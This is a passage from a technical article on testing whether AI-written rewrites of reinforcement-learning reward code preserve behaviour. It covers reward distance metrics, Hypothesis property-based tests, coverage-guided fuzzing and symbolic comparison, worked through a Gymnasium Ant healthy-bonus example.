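for some constant U. The loss is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They also proved a lower bound, which says that some pair of policies always loses at least another fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, while a large distance means that a harmful change of policy exists, though training may not find it. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Skalse and colleagues argue that its upper bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. In their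 tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the distance is harder to estimate by sampling in larger problems. On a simulated robot arm, the STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the method turns all sampling noise into extra distance. The estimates were still in a sensible order, with 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. An engineer could use such estimates to rank several rewrites, but not to decide whether a particular rewrite is acceptable.

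Sparse data causes further errors. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending states, but fewer than 400 of them are possible for an agent that moves one square at a time. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested how missing transitions affect EPIC's canonical form by applying random shaping to one simple reward function 1,000 times. The canonical reward should be the same every time, and it was when every transition was present, but when 77% of transitions were missing the results had a standard deviation of 7.36.

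The SRRD distance adds more averages so that shaping still mostly cancels on the transitions that are present. This matters most when an engineer has only logged rewards. Someone testing a rewrite can usually run both programs on any transition they can construct.

### Where the loose standards fail

Even when two reward functions have the same optimal policy, a difference in scale can matter, because training often weighs the reward against something else. Under the KL penalty from the GPT-2 experiments, for example, the best policy weights each reply by exp(r/β). If two replies are equally likely under the starting model and score 0.5 and 0.3, then with β = 0.1 the best policy makes the better reply about 7 times as likely as the other. If a rewrite doubles every score, the better reply becomes about 55 times as likely. The ranking stays the same, but the penalty is half as strong relative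 to the reward, so it does less to keep the policy close to ordinary text.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that when training adds a bonus for random behaviour, potential shaping leaves the resulting policy unchanged but rescaling the reward changes it. EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all ignore scale, so each would put a rescaled reward function at a distance of 0 from the original and not detect the change in policy.

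Clipping causes a similar problem. Suppose a small treasure earns 0.3, a large one earns 0.8, and the training code clips rewards at 1. If the rewrite multiplies every reward by ten, both treasures earn 1 after clipping, and the agent has no reason to prefer the large one. Clipping can also break potential shaping. If rewards are clipped to between -1 and 1, a single step away from the goal that should carry a penalty of 3 carries a penalty of only 1. Returning in three steps still earns 3, so the agent can gain reward by going round in circles.

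Even without penalties or clipping, shaping can change how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. The best policy stays the same, but an agent with limited training may not reach it.

### What a regression test should compare

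A regression test checks that a change to a program hasn't altered its behaviour. For rewritten reward code, it should by default compare the rewards themselves within a tight tolerance and require NaNs and error types to match. Of the standards that suit rewrites in general, only this one catches a change of scale. Requiring identical bits is a good stricter choice when the AI had no reason to change the arithmetic. Looser standards make sense only if the engineer meant to change the rewards and has checked how the training code uses them.

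Distances between reward functions, such as EPIC, are more useful for sorting differences that a test has already found. If the two versions disagree on thousands of inputs but the EPIC distance is close to 0, the AI has probably rescaled the reward or added shaping, and the engineer can look for a single cause. A large distance suggests that the goal has changed. A small distance doesn't show that the rewrite is correct, because EPIC uses a correlation computed over many inputs, and a rare but important difference barely affects it.

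The distance between two reward functions also doesn't reliably predict how well training will go. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues found that rewards closer to the true one produced better policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between reward functions written by language models and those supplied with robot simulations. Across the tasks, this distance had almost no correlation with the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other). The two results may be compatible, because most of the rewards in the newer experiments were already fairly close to the reference, while those in the maze ranged from nearly perfect to very poor.

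Whichever standard of equivalence is used, the test should compare each term of the reward as well as the total. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that most reward functions written in Python are weighted sums. In a weighted sum, errors in two terms can cancel. Suppose the original adds 2.0 for progress and subtracts 0.5 for effort, while the rewrite adds 2.2 and subtracts 0.7. Both return 1.5 on this input, but both of the rewrite's terms are wrong, and the errors may not cancel on the next input. Comparing terms separately also catches an error in a small term that a relative tolerance on the total would miss when another term is large.

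Language models often write reward code in a form that makes individual terms easy to compare. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) includes examples that return the total along with a dictionary of the separate terms. But in one pair of functions with the same logic, the same term is named "forward_velocity_reward" in one and "velocity_reward" in the other, so the tester may have to match such names by hand first.

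## How is the comparison written as a property-based test?

Once an engineer has decided which differences count, the comparison takes only a few lines of code. In Python, the usual tool is Hypothesis, an open-source library for property-based testing. The engineer writes strategies, which describe the inputs to generate, and a test body, which states the property. Here the property is that the original and the rewrite return equal rewards. Hypothesis runs the body on 100 generated inputs by default. If an input breaks the property, Hypothesis searches for a simpler input that still breaks it, a process called shrinking, and prints the simplest one it finds.

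*Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho et al., 2026) classified 367 Hypothesis tests from open-source projects. The largest group (30%) made this kind of comparison, checking results against a trusted implementation.

### A real change to a reward function

Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, includes one called Ant in which a four-legged robot learns to run forwards. The reward is the robot's forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus penalties for large torques and contact forces. The robot is healthy if its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and every number in its state is finite. According to the changelog in Gymnasium's *Ant* documentation, version 4 of the task gave the bonus on every step, even if the robot was unhealthy, while version 5 gives it only when the robot is healthy.

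The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, announced this deliberate change as a bug fix in October 2024 and reported that it made learning faster. But an AI asked only to tidy the old code could make the same change. The Gymnasium documentation for version 4 already described the bonus as a reward for healthy steps, so code that always adds it looks like an oversight. An AI can also write the version without the check. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote its own Ant simulator, whose reward function added the bonus on every step.

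By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the change only removes a reward of 1 from the last step of those episodes. That would be hard to see in a training curve. Running both versions on the same state shows it immediately, but only if the robot is unhealthy in that state.

The functions below reduce the change to its essentials, using the default settings. They leave out the contact cost, which version 5 also changed.

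```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def original(height, speed, torques):
    return 1.0 + speed - 0.5 * sum(t * t for t in torques)

def rewrite(height, speed, torques):
    bonus = 1.0 if 0.2 <= height <= 1.0 else 0.0
    return bonus + speed - 0.5 * sum(t * t for t in torques)

@given(
    height=st.floats(0.65, 0.85),
    speed=st.floats(-10, 10),
    torques=st.lists(st.floats(-1, 1), min_size=8, max_size=8),
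)
def test_same_reward(height, speed, torques):
    assert original(height, speed, torques) == rewrite(height, speed, torques)
```

The lines under `@given` define the input generator, which produces a height, a speed and eight torques, one for each of the robot's joints. The last line is the property. It can test for exact equality because the rewrite does the remaining arithmetic in the same order as the original.

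### The generator decides what the test can find

This test passes, although the two functions differ. It draws heights from the range the simulator uses to start an episode, 0.65 to 0.85 metres. These heights are all realistic, but the robot is healthy at every one of them, so both functions give the bonus every time. Running a million examples instead of 100 would not reveal the difference.

Replacing the first strategy with `st.floats(0, 1.5)` is enough to expose the difference. The robot is unhealthy below 0.2 metres and above 1.0, which covers 0.7 of the 1.5 metres. If the heights were uniform, about 47% of draws would reveal the difference, and the probability that 100 draws all miss it would be 0.533¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. Hypothesis draws simple and extreme values more often, so the true percentage will be somewhat different, but this bias helps here because the robot is unhealthy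 at both ends of the range.

An engineer can check what a generator produces before trusting a passing test. Hypothesis' *Integrations Reference* describes an `event` function that labels each example and an option that prints how often each label occurred. Labelling every example "healthy" or "unhealthy" would show that the first generator never produced an unhealthy robot. Each branch in the reward code is worth labelling in the same way.

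The number of examples also matters, and engineers often reduce it. In the sample that de Oliveira and colleagues studied, the most common custom setting was 10. That may make sense for slow tests, but a simple reward function runs in microseconds, so an engineer can usually run many thousands of examples.

### Reading a shrunk counterexample

With the wider range, Hypothesis might first find a failure at a height of 1.3127, a speed of −4.81 and eight arbitrary torques. It then tries simpler values and keeps each one only if the test still fails. Setting the torques to zero changes both rewards equally, so the failure remains. The same is true of the speed. The height can also go to zero, because the robot is unhealthy there too. The final report looks like this:

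```text
Falsifying example: test_same_reward(
    height=0.0,
    speed=0.0,
    torques=[0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0],
)
```

For this input, the original returns 1 and the rewrite returns 0. Because everything else is zero, the difference equals the healthy bonus, so the engineer knows which line to read.

A shrunk input is simple but may not be realistic. A height of 0 puts the centre of the torso at floor level, so an engineer might dismiss the failure as impossible. Hypothesis only shrinks to inputs that the strategies could have produced, so excluding impossible heights from the generator prevents this. With a range of 0.3 to 1.5, the shrunk height should be 1.5, because Hypothesis treats 1.5 as simpler than a number such as 1.0001. That failure is much harder to dismiss, because a robot could reach that height by leaping or being thrown into the air.

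Shrinking also doesn't always find the threshold that causes the difference. It does in an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, where an addition function wrongly subtracts when its first number is above 10,000. Hypothesis reports 10001 and 1, and 10001 is the smallest whole number that triggers the bug. In the Ant example, the engineer can't infer the limits of 0.2 and 1.0 from the heights 0.0 and 1.5, and has to read the code or try heights in between.

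After fixing a fault, an engineer can keep its counterexample in the test with the `@example` decorator, which makes Hypothesis try that input on every run. Only 5% of the tests in the sample used it.

If the engineer wanted the change, the comparison can still check that nothing else changed. Computer Things' *Refactoring Invariants* (2024), a newsletter article on testing rewrites, suggests converting the new output to the old form before comparing. For Ant, adding 1 to the rewrite's reward whenever the robot is unhealthy should give the original's reward, apart from rounding. Limiting the generator to healthy heights would also make the test pass, but the test would then miss a mistake in the torque cost for unhealthy robots.

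### Letting Hypothesis write the test

Hypothesis can write a first version of the comparison itself. If both functions are in a file called `rewards.py`, the command is:

```text
hypothesis write --equivalent rewards.original rewards.rewrite
```

The command prints a test that calls both functions and asserts that their results are equal. According to the Hypothesis source code, it chooses strategies from type annotations if there are any, then from the documentation in the code, the default values and finally the parameter names. For example, a parameter called `reward` or `angle` gets decimal numbers. The names `height`, `speed` and `torques` match none of its rules, so for the Ant functions it would insert the placeholder `st.nothing()` three times, and the engineer must replace each one.

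Adding type annotations removes the placeholders, but a parameter annotated as `float` can then receive any floating-point value, including NaN. If the speed is NaN, both functions return NaN and the assertion fails, so even two identical functions would not pass. The generated assertion also has no tolerance, so the engineer has to add one for most ports.

Mismatched parameter names can also cause false alarms. Hypothesis passes the same value to both functions only where the parameter names match. If the AI renamed `height` to `torso_z`, the test would draw the two heights independently and compare rewards for different inputs.

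By default, the generated test fails if either function raises an error. With the option `--errors-equivalent`, the test runs the original first. If the original raises an error, the rewrite must raise the same type of error or a subclass of it. If the original returns a number, the rewrite must return an equal one.

De Oliveira and colleagues compared Hypothesis's templates with 203 real tests of the kinds it can write. Hypothesis could have written 37 of them (18%) in full. Another 61 matched a template but needed extra code, and the other 105 didn't fit a template. Of the 110 tests that checked code against a trusted implementation, the kind needed here, Hypothesis could have written only 15 (14%) in full.

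These figures probably understate how useful the command is, because one author judged every test by hand and required a close match. One test didn't qualify because its comparison was inside a helper function. A reward test that calls a helper to compare numbers within a tolerance could be disqualified for the same reason, although an engineer could make the needed change in a minute. Writing the strategies takes more work. Of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow, 78 were about generating data, more than on any other topic. An AI can write the strategies too, but then someone has to check them.

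### Generating valid states

Real reward code often takes a whole simulator state, whose parts have to be consistent with each other. A generator that draws each part separately will mostly produce states that can't occur. For instance, the Ant's forward reward is the distance the torso moved divided by the time between actions, which is 0.05 seconds. If a generator draws both positions independently between −100 and 100 metres, they will be about 67 metres apart on average, which gives a typical speed of over 1,300 metres per second. At that speed, a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand would hide a missing bonus of 1.

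It is better to draw a speed and compute the second position from it:

```python
@st.composite
def positions(draw):
    before = draw(st.floats(-100, 100))
    speed = draw(st.floats(-10, 10))
    return before, before + speed * 0.05
```

The same approach works for the torso's orientation, which the simulator stores as four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. The generator can draw four numbers that aren't all zero and divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares. Using Hypothesis's `assume` function to filter out unsuitable inputs would discard nearly all of them, because the squares of four random numbers almost never add up to 1.

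When the interface has changed, the generator should create one state and write it in both formats. Version 4 of Ant could include the forces on 14 bodies in the robot's observation. The first body was the world, and its six numbers were always 0. Version 5 removed those numbers, which moved every other body forward by one place. A test can draw forces for the 13 real bodies, pass them directly to the new code, and put six zeros in front for the old code. If the test passed the same array to both versions, it would report differences caused only by the test.

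Some tasks have so few valid states that random generation is unnecessary. *Agent2World* (2025), a paper on using AI agents to write simulators, describes the CliffWalking puzzle, in which an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. Moving onto one of the 10 cliff squares gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and reaching the goal ends the episode. This leaves 37 of the 48 squares from which the agent can choose a move. With four possible moves from each, an ordinary loop can compare both versions on all 148 cases. *Agent2World* scores a simulator on the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Comparing all three is also useful for rewrites, because one health check often controls both the reward and the end of the episode.

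### Values around every constant

A wide range can still miss a difference at a single point. Suppose the AI replaces `0.2 <= height <= 1.0` with `0.2 < height < 1.0`. The two conditions disagree only at exactly 0.2 and exactly 1.0, and a uniform draw from 0 to 1.5 would almost never produce either number. The generator can include them deliberately, along with the nearest number on each side:

```python
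import math

def around(c):
    return [math.nextafter(c, -math.inf), c, math.nextafter(c, math.inf)]

heights = st.floats(0, 1.5) | st.sampled_from(around(0.2) + around(1.0))
```

The vertical bar tells Hypothesis to use either strategy. If it picks each strategy half the time and each of the six special values equally often, one example in six reveals the changed condition. The chance that 100 examples all miss it is then about one in 80 million.

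The engineer should collect constants from both versions, because a rewrite can add a limit that the original lacks. Some limits apply to a computed value instead of an input. For example, if a rewrite caps the forward speed at 2 metres per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the generator needs movements of just under and just over 0.1 metres.

Constants also show where the generator needs to go beyond the usual range. The Ant's contact cost first clips each force to between −1 and 1. If the generator used the same limits, clipping would never change anything, and a rewrite without it would pass. Forces of 5 or −20 would expose the missing code. The generator also needs a few NaN and infinite values, since Gymnasium counts a robot with either in its state as unhealthy. Hypothesis leaves them out when a strategy has both a lower and an upper limit, so the engineer has to add them.

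For a 32-bit port, `width=32` makes `st.floats` generate only numbers that a 32-bit float can represent exactly, so the engineer doesn't have to round the inputs.

The test needs to generate settings as well as other inputs. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* contains a port of Gymnasium's Ant to another reinforcement learning library. The port adds the healthy bonus only if the robot is healthy and the setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` is on. That setting is on by default, so the port follows version 5's rule by default. If a user turns the setting off to let episodes continue after a fall, the port never gives the bonus, while version 5 still gives it on healthy steps. A comparison that used only the default settings would miss this difference, but generating that one setting with `st.booleans()` would be enough to find it.

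### Batches and sequences of calls

A GPU port usually scores many states at once, while the original scores one at a time. The test can run the original on each state in a loop, run the port once on the whole batch, and compare the two lists of rewards. Some mistakes appear only in a batch. For example, a port might remove the bonus from every robot in the batch if any of them is unhealthy. Batches of one wouldn't reveal this, nor would batches in which every robot has the same height. If each height is uniform between 0 and 1.5, about 75% of batches of three contain both healthy and unhealthy robots.

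Some batch sizes can also hide a mistake. The torques for a batch form a table with one row per robot and eight columns. If the port sums each column instead of each row, it always gets eight numbers. With eight robots, that is the right number, so a check of the output's shape would pass even though the values are wrong. With three robots, the port either raises an error or returns the wrong number of rewards. A short list of sizes, such as 0, 1, 3, 8 and 64, covers these cases and an empty batch.

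A short list also saves time, since JAX recompiles the function for each new input shape. Compilation can also cause a false failure, because Hypothesis by default fails a test if one example takes more than 200 milliseconds. Setting `deadline=None` removes that limit. Of the 90 tests in the sample that changed the limit, 65 removed it.

Reward code that remembers earlier steps, such as the one-time key bonus with its flag, needs a sequence of calls. The generator can produce a list of events, and the test can apply each one to both versions:

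```python
events = st.lists(st.sampled_from(["key", "no key", "reset"]), max_size=20)

@given(events)
def test_same_sequence(events):
    old, new = Original(), Rewrite()
    for event in events:
        if event == "reset":
            old.reset()
            new.reset()
        else:
            assert old.reward(event) == new.reward(event)
```

If the rewrite omits the flag, the shortest counterexample is two steps with the key. The original returns 0.2 and then 0, while the rewrite returns 0.2 twice. If the rewrite never clears the flag, the shortest counterexample is a step with the key, a reset and another step with the key. A test that only covered one attempt at the puzzle would miss that fault. Hypothesis also has a framework for stateful tests, which is useful when the actions have arguments or depend on each other. The engineer defines the possible actions, and Hypothesis generates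 and shrinks sequences of them.

Both versions must start fresh for every example, because a flag left over from one example can change the result of the next. They also need separate copies of the inputs. If the original clips an array in place, a rewrite that receives the same array gets the clipped numbers and may wrongly appear to agree. *Refactoring Invariants* recommends giving each function its own objects to modify and then comparing the changes. For the key bonus, that means comparing the rewards and both sets of stored flags after each step, which can reveal a wrong flag before it affects any reward.

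NumPy and JAX produce different random numbers from the same seed, so a correct port of a noisy reward will return different values from the original. The simplest solution is to draw the noise in the test's input generator and pass it to both versions.

### Rules that each version must satisfy alone

A comparison can only find differences, so it can't detect a mistake that both versions share. In the Ant example, a rewrite that kept the bug from version 4 would pass, and one that fixed it would fail. The Hypothesis documentation similarly criticizes tools that generate tests from existing code for treating the code's current behavior as correct.

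Engineers can catch some shared mistakes with rules based on what the reward is supposed to do. For Ant, the documentation supplies an obvious one, which is that an unhealthy robot gets no healthy bonus. The code in version 4 would fail this test without any rewrite to compare it with. Another rule is that larger torques never raise the reward if everything else stays the same:

```python
@given(
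    height=st.floats(0, 1.5),
    speed=st.floats(-10, 10),
    torques=st.lists(st.floats(-1, 1), min_size=8, max_size=8),
    scale=st.floats(0, 1),
)
def test_torque_never_pays(height, speed, torques, scale):
    smaller = [t * scale for t in torques]
    assert rewrite(height, speed, torques) <= rewrite(height, speed, smaller)
```

Checking that a larger torque lowers the reward would catch a torque penalty that both versions add instead of subtracting. The test has to call the reward function directly with a fixed speed, because in the simulator a larger torque could make the robot run faster and earn more reward.

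Other rules compare a function's results for related inputs. Scoring a batch containing one state should give the same reward as scoring that state alone. Reordering the robots in a batch should reorder their rewards and change nothing else. For Ant, moving the robot sideways shouldn't affect the reward, because only forward movement counts. These rules also work when the original can't produce a reward to compare against, for example because a batch would take too long to score or an input makes it crash.

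A wrong function can still satisfy many of the rules. For example, one that always returns 0 satisfies the torque rule, the batch rules and the sideways rule. Comparing its output with the original's catches the error at once, so it is best to run both the rule tests and the comparison with the same generators.

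## How does coverage guidance reach edge cases?

Hypothesis normally generates examples without tracking which lines of the reward code earlier examples ran. That works if one input in a hundred reveals a difference between the two versions, but not if the difference appears only when several unlikely conditions hold at once. Coverage-guided fuzzing can meet such conditions one at a time.

### The search loop

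The fuzzer starts with a few inputs, called the corpus. It picks one, makes a small change such as flipping a bit or deleting a byte, and runs the program on the result. It records which branches ran, where a branch is one of the two ways a condition can go. If the new input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds that input to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input. It then repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

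Suppose a warehouse robot earns a bonus for delivering item 7 to square 42 on step 99, and the rewrite omits this bonus:

```python
def original(square, item, step):
    if square == 42:
        if item == 7:
            if step == 99:
                return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

If each value is a random whole number from 0 to 99, an input meets each condition one time in 100 and all three one time in a million, so random testing needs a million tries on average. A fuzzer needs about 100 tries to find an input with square 42, and it keeps that input because it runs a new branch. It can then find the right item in about 100 more tries by changing only the item, and the right step in another 100 by changing only the step, for a total of about 300.

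This assumes that the fuzzer always works on its most advanced input and always changes the right value. If it picks one of the three values at random, each stage takes 300 tries and the total is 900. If it also picks its input at random from the corpus, the stages take 300, 600 and 900 tries, or 1,800 in total. Real fuzzers mutate bytes and often spoil a value that was already right, so they need more tries, but usually far fewer than a million.

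The code also has to check the conditions one at a time. If it computed `(square == 42) & (item == 7) & (step == 99)` and branched once on the result, an input that met two conditions would run the same code as one that met none, so the search would again need about a million tries.

Some fuzzers also use the values the program compares. Google's *How the Atheris Python Fuzzer Works* (2020) explains that Atheris, a fuzzer for Python, reports comparisons of integers and of text to libFuzzer, which generates its inputs. If the program compares an input with 42, libFuzzer can then use 42 in later inputs instead of producing it only by chance. Google doesn't mention comparisons of decimal numbers, which are the most common kind in reward code for simulated robots.

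Coverage guidance helps much less if the generator already produces well-formed inputs. Khuong (2020), in *How hard is it to guide test case generators with branch coverage*, used Hypothesis to search for Heartbleed, a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. With a description of the request format, Hypothesis found the flaw after 535 calls on average. Adding branch coverage reduced that to about 470, probably because the format description had already made the flaw much easier to find.

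### How DIFUZZI works

A fuzzer mutates raw bytes, and most byte strings aren't valid inputs. Google's *Atheris* (2026) includes an example function that decompresses its input and fails if the result is the text "FU". After two million tries, Atheris hadn't produced any input that would decompress. An engineer can add a helper that decompresses each input, mutates the result and compresses it again. With this helper, Atheris found the failure in seconds.

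DIFUZZI, Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing tool, has a language model write a generator that turns a string of bytes into a valid input. The engineer supplies the original code, the rewrite, at least one example input and, optionally, a description of the task. In Dristi and Dwyer's binary search example, the generator builds a sorted list of distinct integers and picks a search target that is only sometimes in the list.

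DIFUZZI checks the generator before using it. The generator must compile and provide the expected function. It must also turn 100 random byte strings into inputs without an error or a timeout, and the original must run normally on each of those inputs. If a check fails, DIFUZZI sends the error messages and failing examples back to the model. It gives up if no generator passes within three attempts.

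DIFUZZI then builds a single fuzz target, the function the fuzzer calls repeatedly. Each call generates an input, runs both programs on it and compares their outputs. The fuzzer measures coverage in both programs because either may have a branch the other lacks. For example, if a rewrite adds a cap on speed, only the rewrite's coverage shows when an input first reaches the cap. By default, DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

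Dristi and Dwyer leave the generator out of the coverage measurement. The generator has its own branches, such as the choice between a target from the list and an unrelated number. If those branches counted, the fuzzer would keep inputs that did something new only in the generator, and it would spend part of its time exploring the generator instead of the two programs.

In Dristi and Dwyer's tests, the generated inputs covered an average of 96% of the branches in the Python originals and 99% in the Java ones. Only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original fail. But an input counts as valid if the original runs normally on it. A reward function can return a number for a robot 50 metres in the air, so this check would accept a generator that produces impossible states.

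The check also makes DIFUZZI less likely to find differences in error handling, because it steers the generator away from inputs on which the original raises an error. A rewrite that returns 0 for those inputs could appear to match the original. If both programs fail, DIFUZZI counts that as agreement.

DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so checking stored flags requires a wrapper that makes a sequence of calls and returns all the rewards and flags. DIFUZZI can't yet compare programs in different languages.

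### Fuzzing an existing Hypothesis test

An engineer who has already written the comparison as a Hypothesis test can reuse its strategies with HypoFuzz, which runs existing Hypothesis tests with coverage guidance and gives priority to those where progress seems likely. The Hypothesis documentation suggests HypoFuzz for tests that need more than 100,000 examples.

Atheris can run the same tests through a method called `fuzz_one_input`, which turns a byte string into an example and runs the test once. Hypothesis recommends HypoFuzz for code written entirely in Python, and external fuzzers such as Atheris for compiled extensions. With Atheris, the Ant comparison could look like this:

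```python
import sys
import atheris
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

with atheris.instrument_imports():
    import rewards

@given(
    height=st.floats(0, 1.5),
    speed=st.floats(-10, 10),
    torques=st.lists(st.floats(-1, 1), min_size=8, max_size=8),
)
def test_same_reward(height, speed, torques):
    old = rewards.original(height, speed, torques)
    new = rewards.rewrite(height, speed, torques)
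    assert old == new

@atheris.instrument_func
def run(data):
    test_same_reward.hypothesis.fuzz_one_input(data)

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, run)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

Atheris measures coverage in the modules imported inside the `with` block. Importing Hypothesis outside the block keeps the input generator out of the measurement, as in DIFUZZI. The short `run` function is there because Atheris stops with an error if its first two inputs don't reach any measured code. The first input is empty, so Hypothesis can't turn it into an example.

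If the test fails, `fuzz_one_input` saves the failing example in Hypothesis's database. Running the test normally afterwards replays that example and shrinks it.

### Why vectorised code gives the fuzzer little guidance

Vectorised code applies each operation to a whole batch of states at once, usually without any "if" statements. A GPU port of the Ant's healthy bonus might contain these lines:

```python
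healthy = (height >= 0.2) & (height <= 1.0)
bonus = jnp.where(healthy, 1.0, 0.0)
```

The JAX function `jnp.where` takes two already computed values and selects one for each state. The code that computes both values runs for every input, whether or not the robot is healthy, so the first input already gives full coverage. Later inputs add no coverage, so the fuzzer discards them and keeps randomly changing its starting inputs, which may work less well than drawing new ones from Hypothesis.

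Compilation can remove even the limited information that coverage provides. Atheris measures coverage by adding instructions to Python bytecode, the form of the program that Python runs. JAX runs the Python function once to record its operations, compiles them, and reuses the compiled version for later inputs of the same shape without running the measured Python code again. Google notes that compiled extensions need their own instrumentation. Engineers can add it when they build their own C++ code, but adding it to GPU code that JAX generates while the program runs is much harder.

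Coverage can also be misleading if the engineer includes JAX's own Python code in the measurement. A new batch size makes JAX recompile, which may run lines that had not run before. The fuzzer then collects unusual batch sizes instead of unusual states.

If the original uses ordinary "if" statements, the simplest remedy is to measure coverage on the original. The fuzzer then looks for inputs that reach each of the original's branches, and the test runs the port on the same inputs. This doesn't guide the search to conditions that exist only in the port, such as a newly added cap on speed.

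An engineer can also turn the conditions back into branches with a small function that exists only for the test:

```python
@atheris.instrument_func
def record(too_low, too_high, fast):
    code = 0
    if too_low:
        code += 1
    if too_high:
        code += 2
    if fast:
        code += 4
    return code
```

Before comparing the rewards, the test calls `record(height < 0.2, height > 1.0, speed > 2)`. The fuzzer then keeps the first input that makes each condition true. The recorded conditions should include those from both versions of the code and the limits in every minimum, maximum and clip operation. Taking them from the code is safer than asking the AI that wrote the rewrite, which may leave out the condition it got wrong.

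### Searching for larger differences

Coverage isn't the only possible guide. Hypothesis's `target` function takes a number, and Hypothesis then searches for inputs that make the number larger. In a comparison test, that number can be the gap between the two rewards:

```python
gap = abs(old - new)
target(gap)
assert gap <= 0.001
```

This works even if neither version has any branches. Hypothesis' *API Reference* demonstrates it with a test that adds three numbers in two different orders and requires the totals to differ by less than 2. The test almost always passes without `target`, but adding it makes Hypothesis look for numbers that increase the rounding error.

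A search of this kind works best when the gap grows gradually. For example, the rounding error in a 32-bit port's speed calculation tends to grow with distance from the start. For the Ant, it can reach about 0.00002 metres per second at 10 metres and about 0.0012 at 1,000 metres, which is above the tolerance of 0.001. Hypothesis can therefore move gradually towards the positions that fail.

A missing bonus gives no such guidance, because the gap is 0 on almost every input and jumps to 1 only when the robot meets the bonus's conditions. It's better here to target the distance to a threshold. For example, `target(-abs(height - 0.2))` pushes the search towards heights near 0.2, where a changed comparison is most likely to affect the reward.

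Hypothesis requires the target to be finite, so the test has to handle NaN and infinite rewards first. If the tolerance is relative, the test should divide the gap between the two rewards by the allowed error. Otherwise the search may favour very large rewards, where a large gap is acceptable. According to the Hypothesis documentation, a badly chosen target can lead the search away from bugs, and the effect of targeting becomes noticeable above 1,000 examples and obvious at around 10,000, so the default of 100 is too low.

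If Hypothesis finds a failing input, it may shrink that input until the gap between the two rewards is only just above the tolerance, which makes a serious bug look like rounding error. The test statistics can reveal this because they include the largest gap found.

Another approach is to keep inputs that produce a new combination of outputs from the two programs. *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two programs that check a file's version number. Program A accepts even numbers from 1 to 7 and program B accepts even numbers from 3 to 7, so 2 is the only number that one accepts and the other rejects. Both return 0 to accept a file, −1 if the number is odd and −2 if it is out of range, but A checks for odd numbers first and B checks the range first.

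Suppose the fuzzer has already tried 7 and 0. Trying 1 doesn't run a new branch in either program, so a coverage-guided fuzzer discards it. But A returns −1 and B returns −2, a combination that hasn't occurred before, so NEZHA keeps the 1. It doesn't report a bug yet because both programs rejected the file. Adding 1 then gives 2, which A accepts and B rejects.

Petsios and colleagues compared these guides on six libraries that check internet security certificates, running each guide 100 times with 100,000 inputs per run. Looking for new output combinations found 521 distinct disagreements, coverage of all six libraries found 400, and random mutation with no guidance found none. Coverage also found 48 disagreements that both of their new methods missed, so it makes sense to use more than one guide.

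Output combinations are less useful if the outputs contain too little information. When Petsios and colleagues limited three of the libraries to 16 error codes, NEZHA found no disagreements. A verifier that only accepts or rejects is an extreme case, because any combination other than two acceptances or two rejections is already a disagreement. Decimal rewards contain too much information. Almost every input produces a new pair of numbers, so the fuzzer would keep nearly every input.

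A reasonable compromise for reward code is to record which reward terms are nonzero in each version and keep inputs that produce a new combination. An engineer would have to build this into the test because Columbia University's *NEZHA* repository has been archived since May 2019.

### Full branch coverage can still miss a wrong constant

Running every branch doesn't test every value that can reach it. The following function penalises strong contact forces but limits the penalty to 0.5:

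```python
def original(force: float) -> float:
    if force > 1:
        return -min(0.001 * force, 0.5)
    return 0.0
```

Suppose the rewrite changes the limit to 0.6. Forces of 0 and 20 run both branches in each version, and both versions return 0 and −0.02. These two inputs give complete coverage, but the versions differ only when the force is above 500. The limit applies to the penalty, so the generator must produce forces around 500 and 600, not 0.5 and 0.6.

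Coverage also reveals little about which combinations of conditions have been tested. If a reward function checks ten independent conditions one after another, one input that meets them all and another that meets none will run every branch. But there are 1,024 combinations, and a rewrite may go wrong only when two particular bonuses apply together.

Hypothesis has an experimental observability feature that records which lines each example ran, along with the example's inputs and target scores. An engineer could use these records to check the range of forces that reached the contact penalty, which is more informative than knowing only that the line ran.

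### Solving for an input that differs

Symbolic comparison treats the inputs as unknowns and looks for values that make the two programs return different outputs. It follows a path through each program, collects the conditions for taking those paths, and uses a solver to check whether any input meets all the conditions and gives different outputs. For the contact penalty, one path through the original requires a force above 500 and returns −0.5. The rewrite still returns −0.001 times the force until the force reaches 600. From these conditions, a solver can find a force of 550, for which the original returns −0.5 and the rewrite returns −0.55.

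CrossHair, an open-source Python tool, does this with a command called `diffbehavior`:

```text
crosshair diffbehavior rewards.original rewards.rewrite
```

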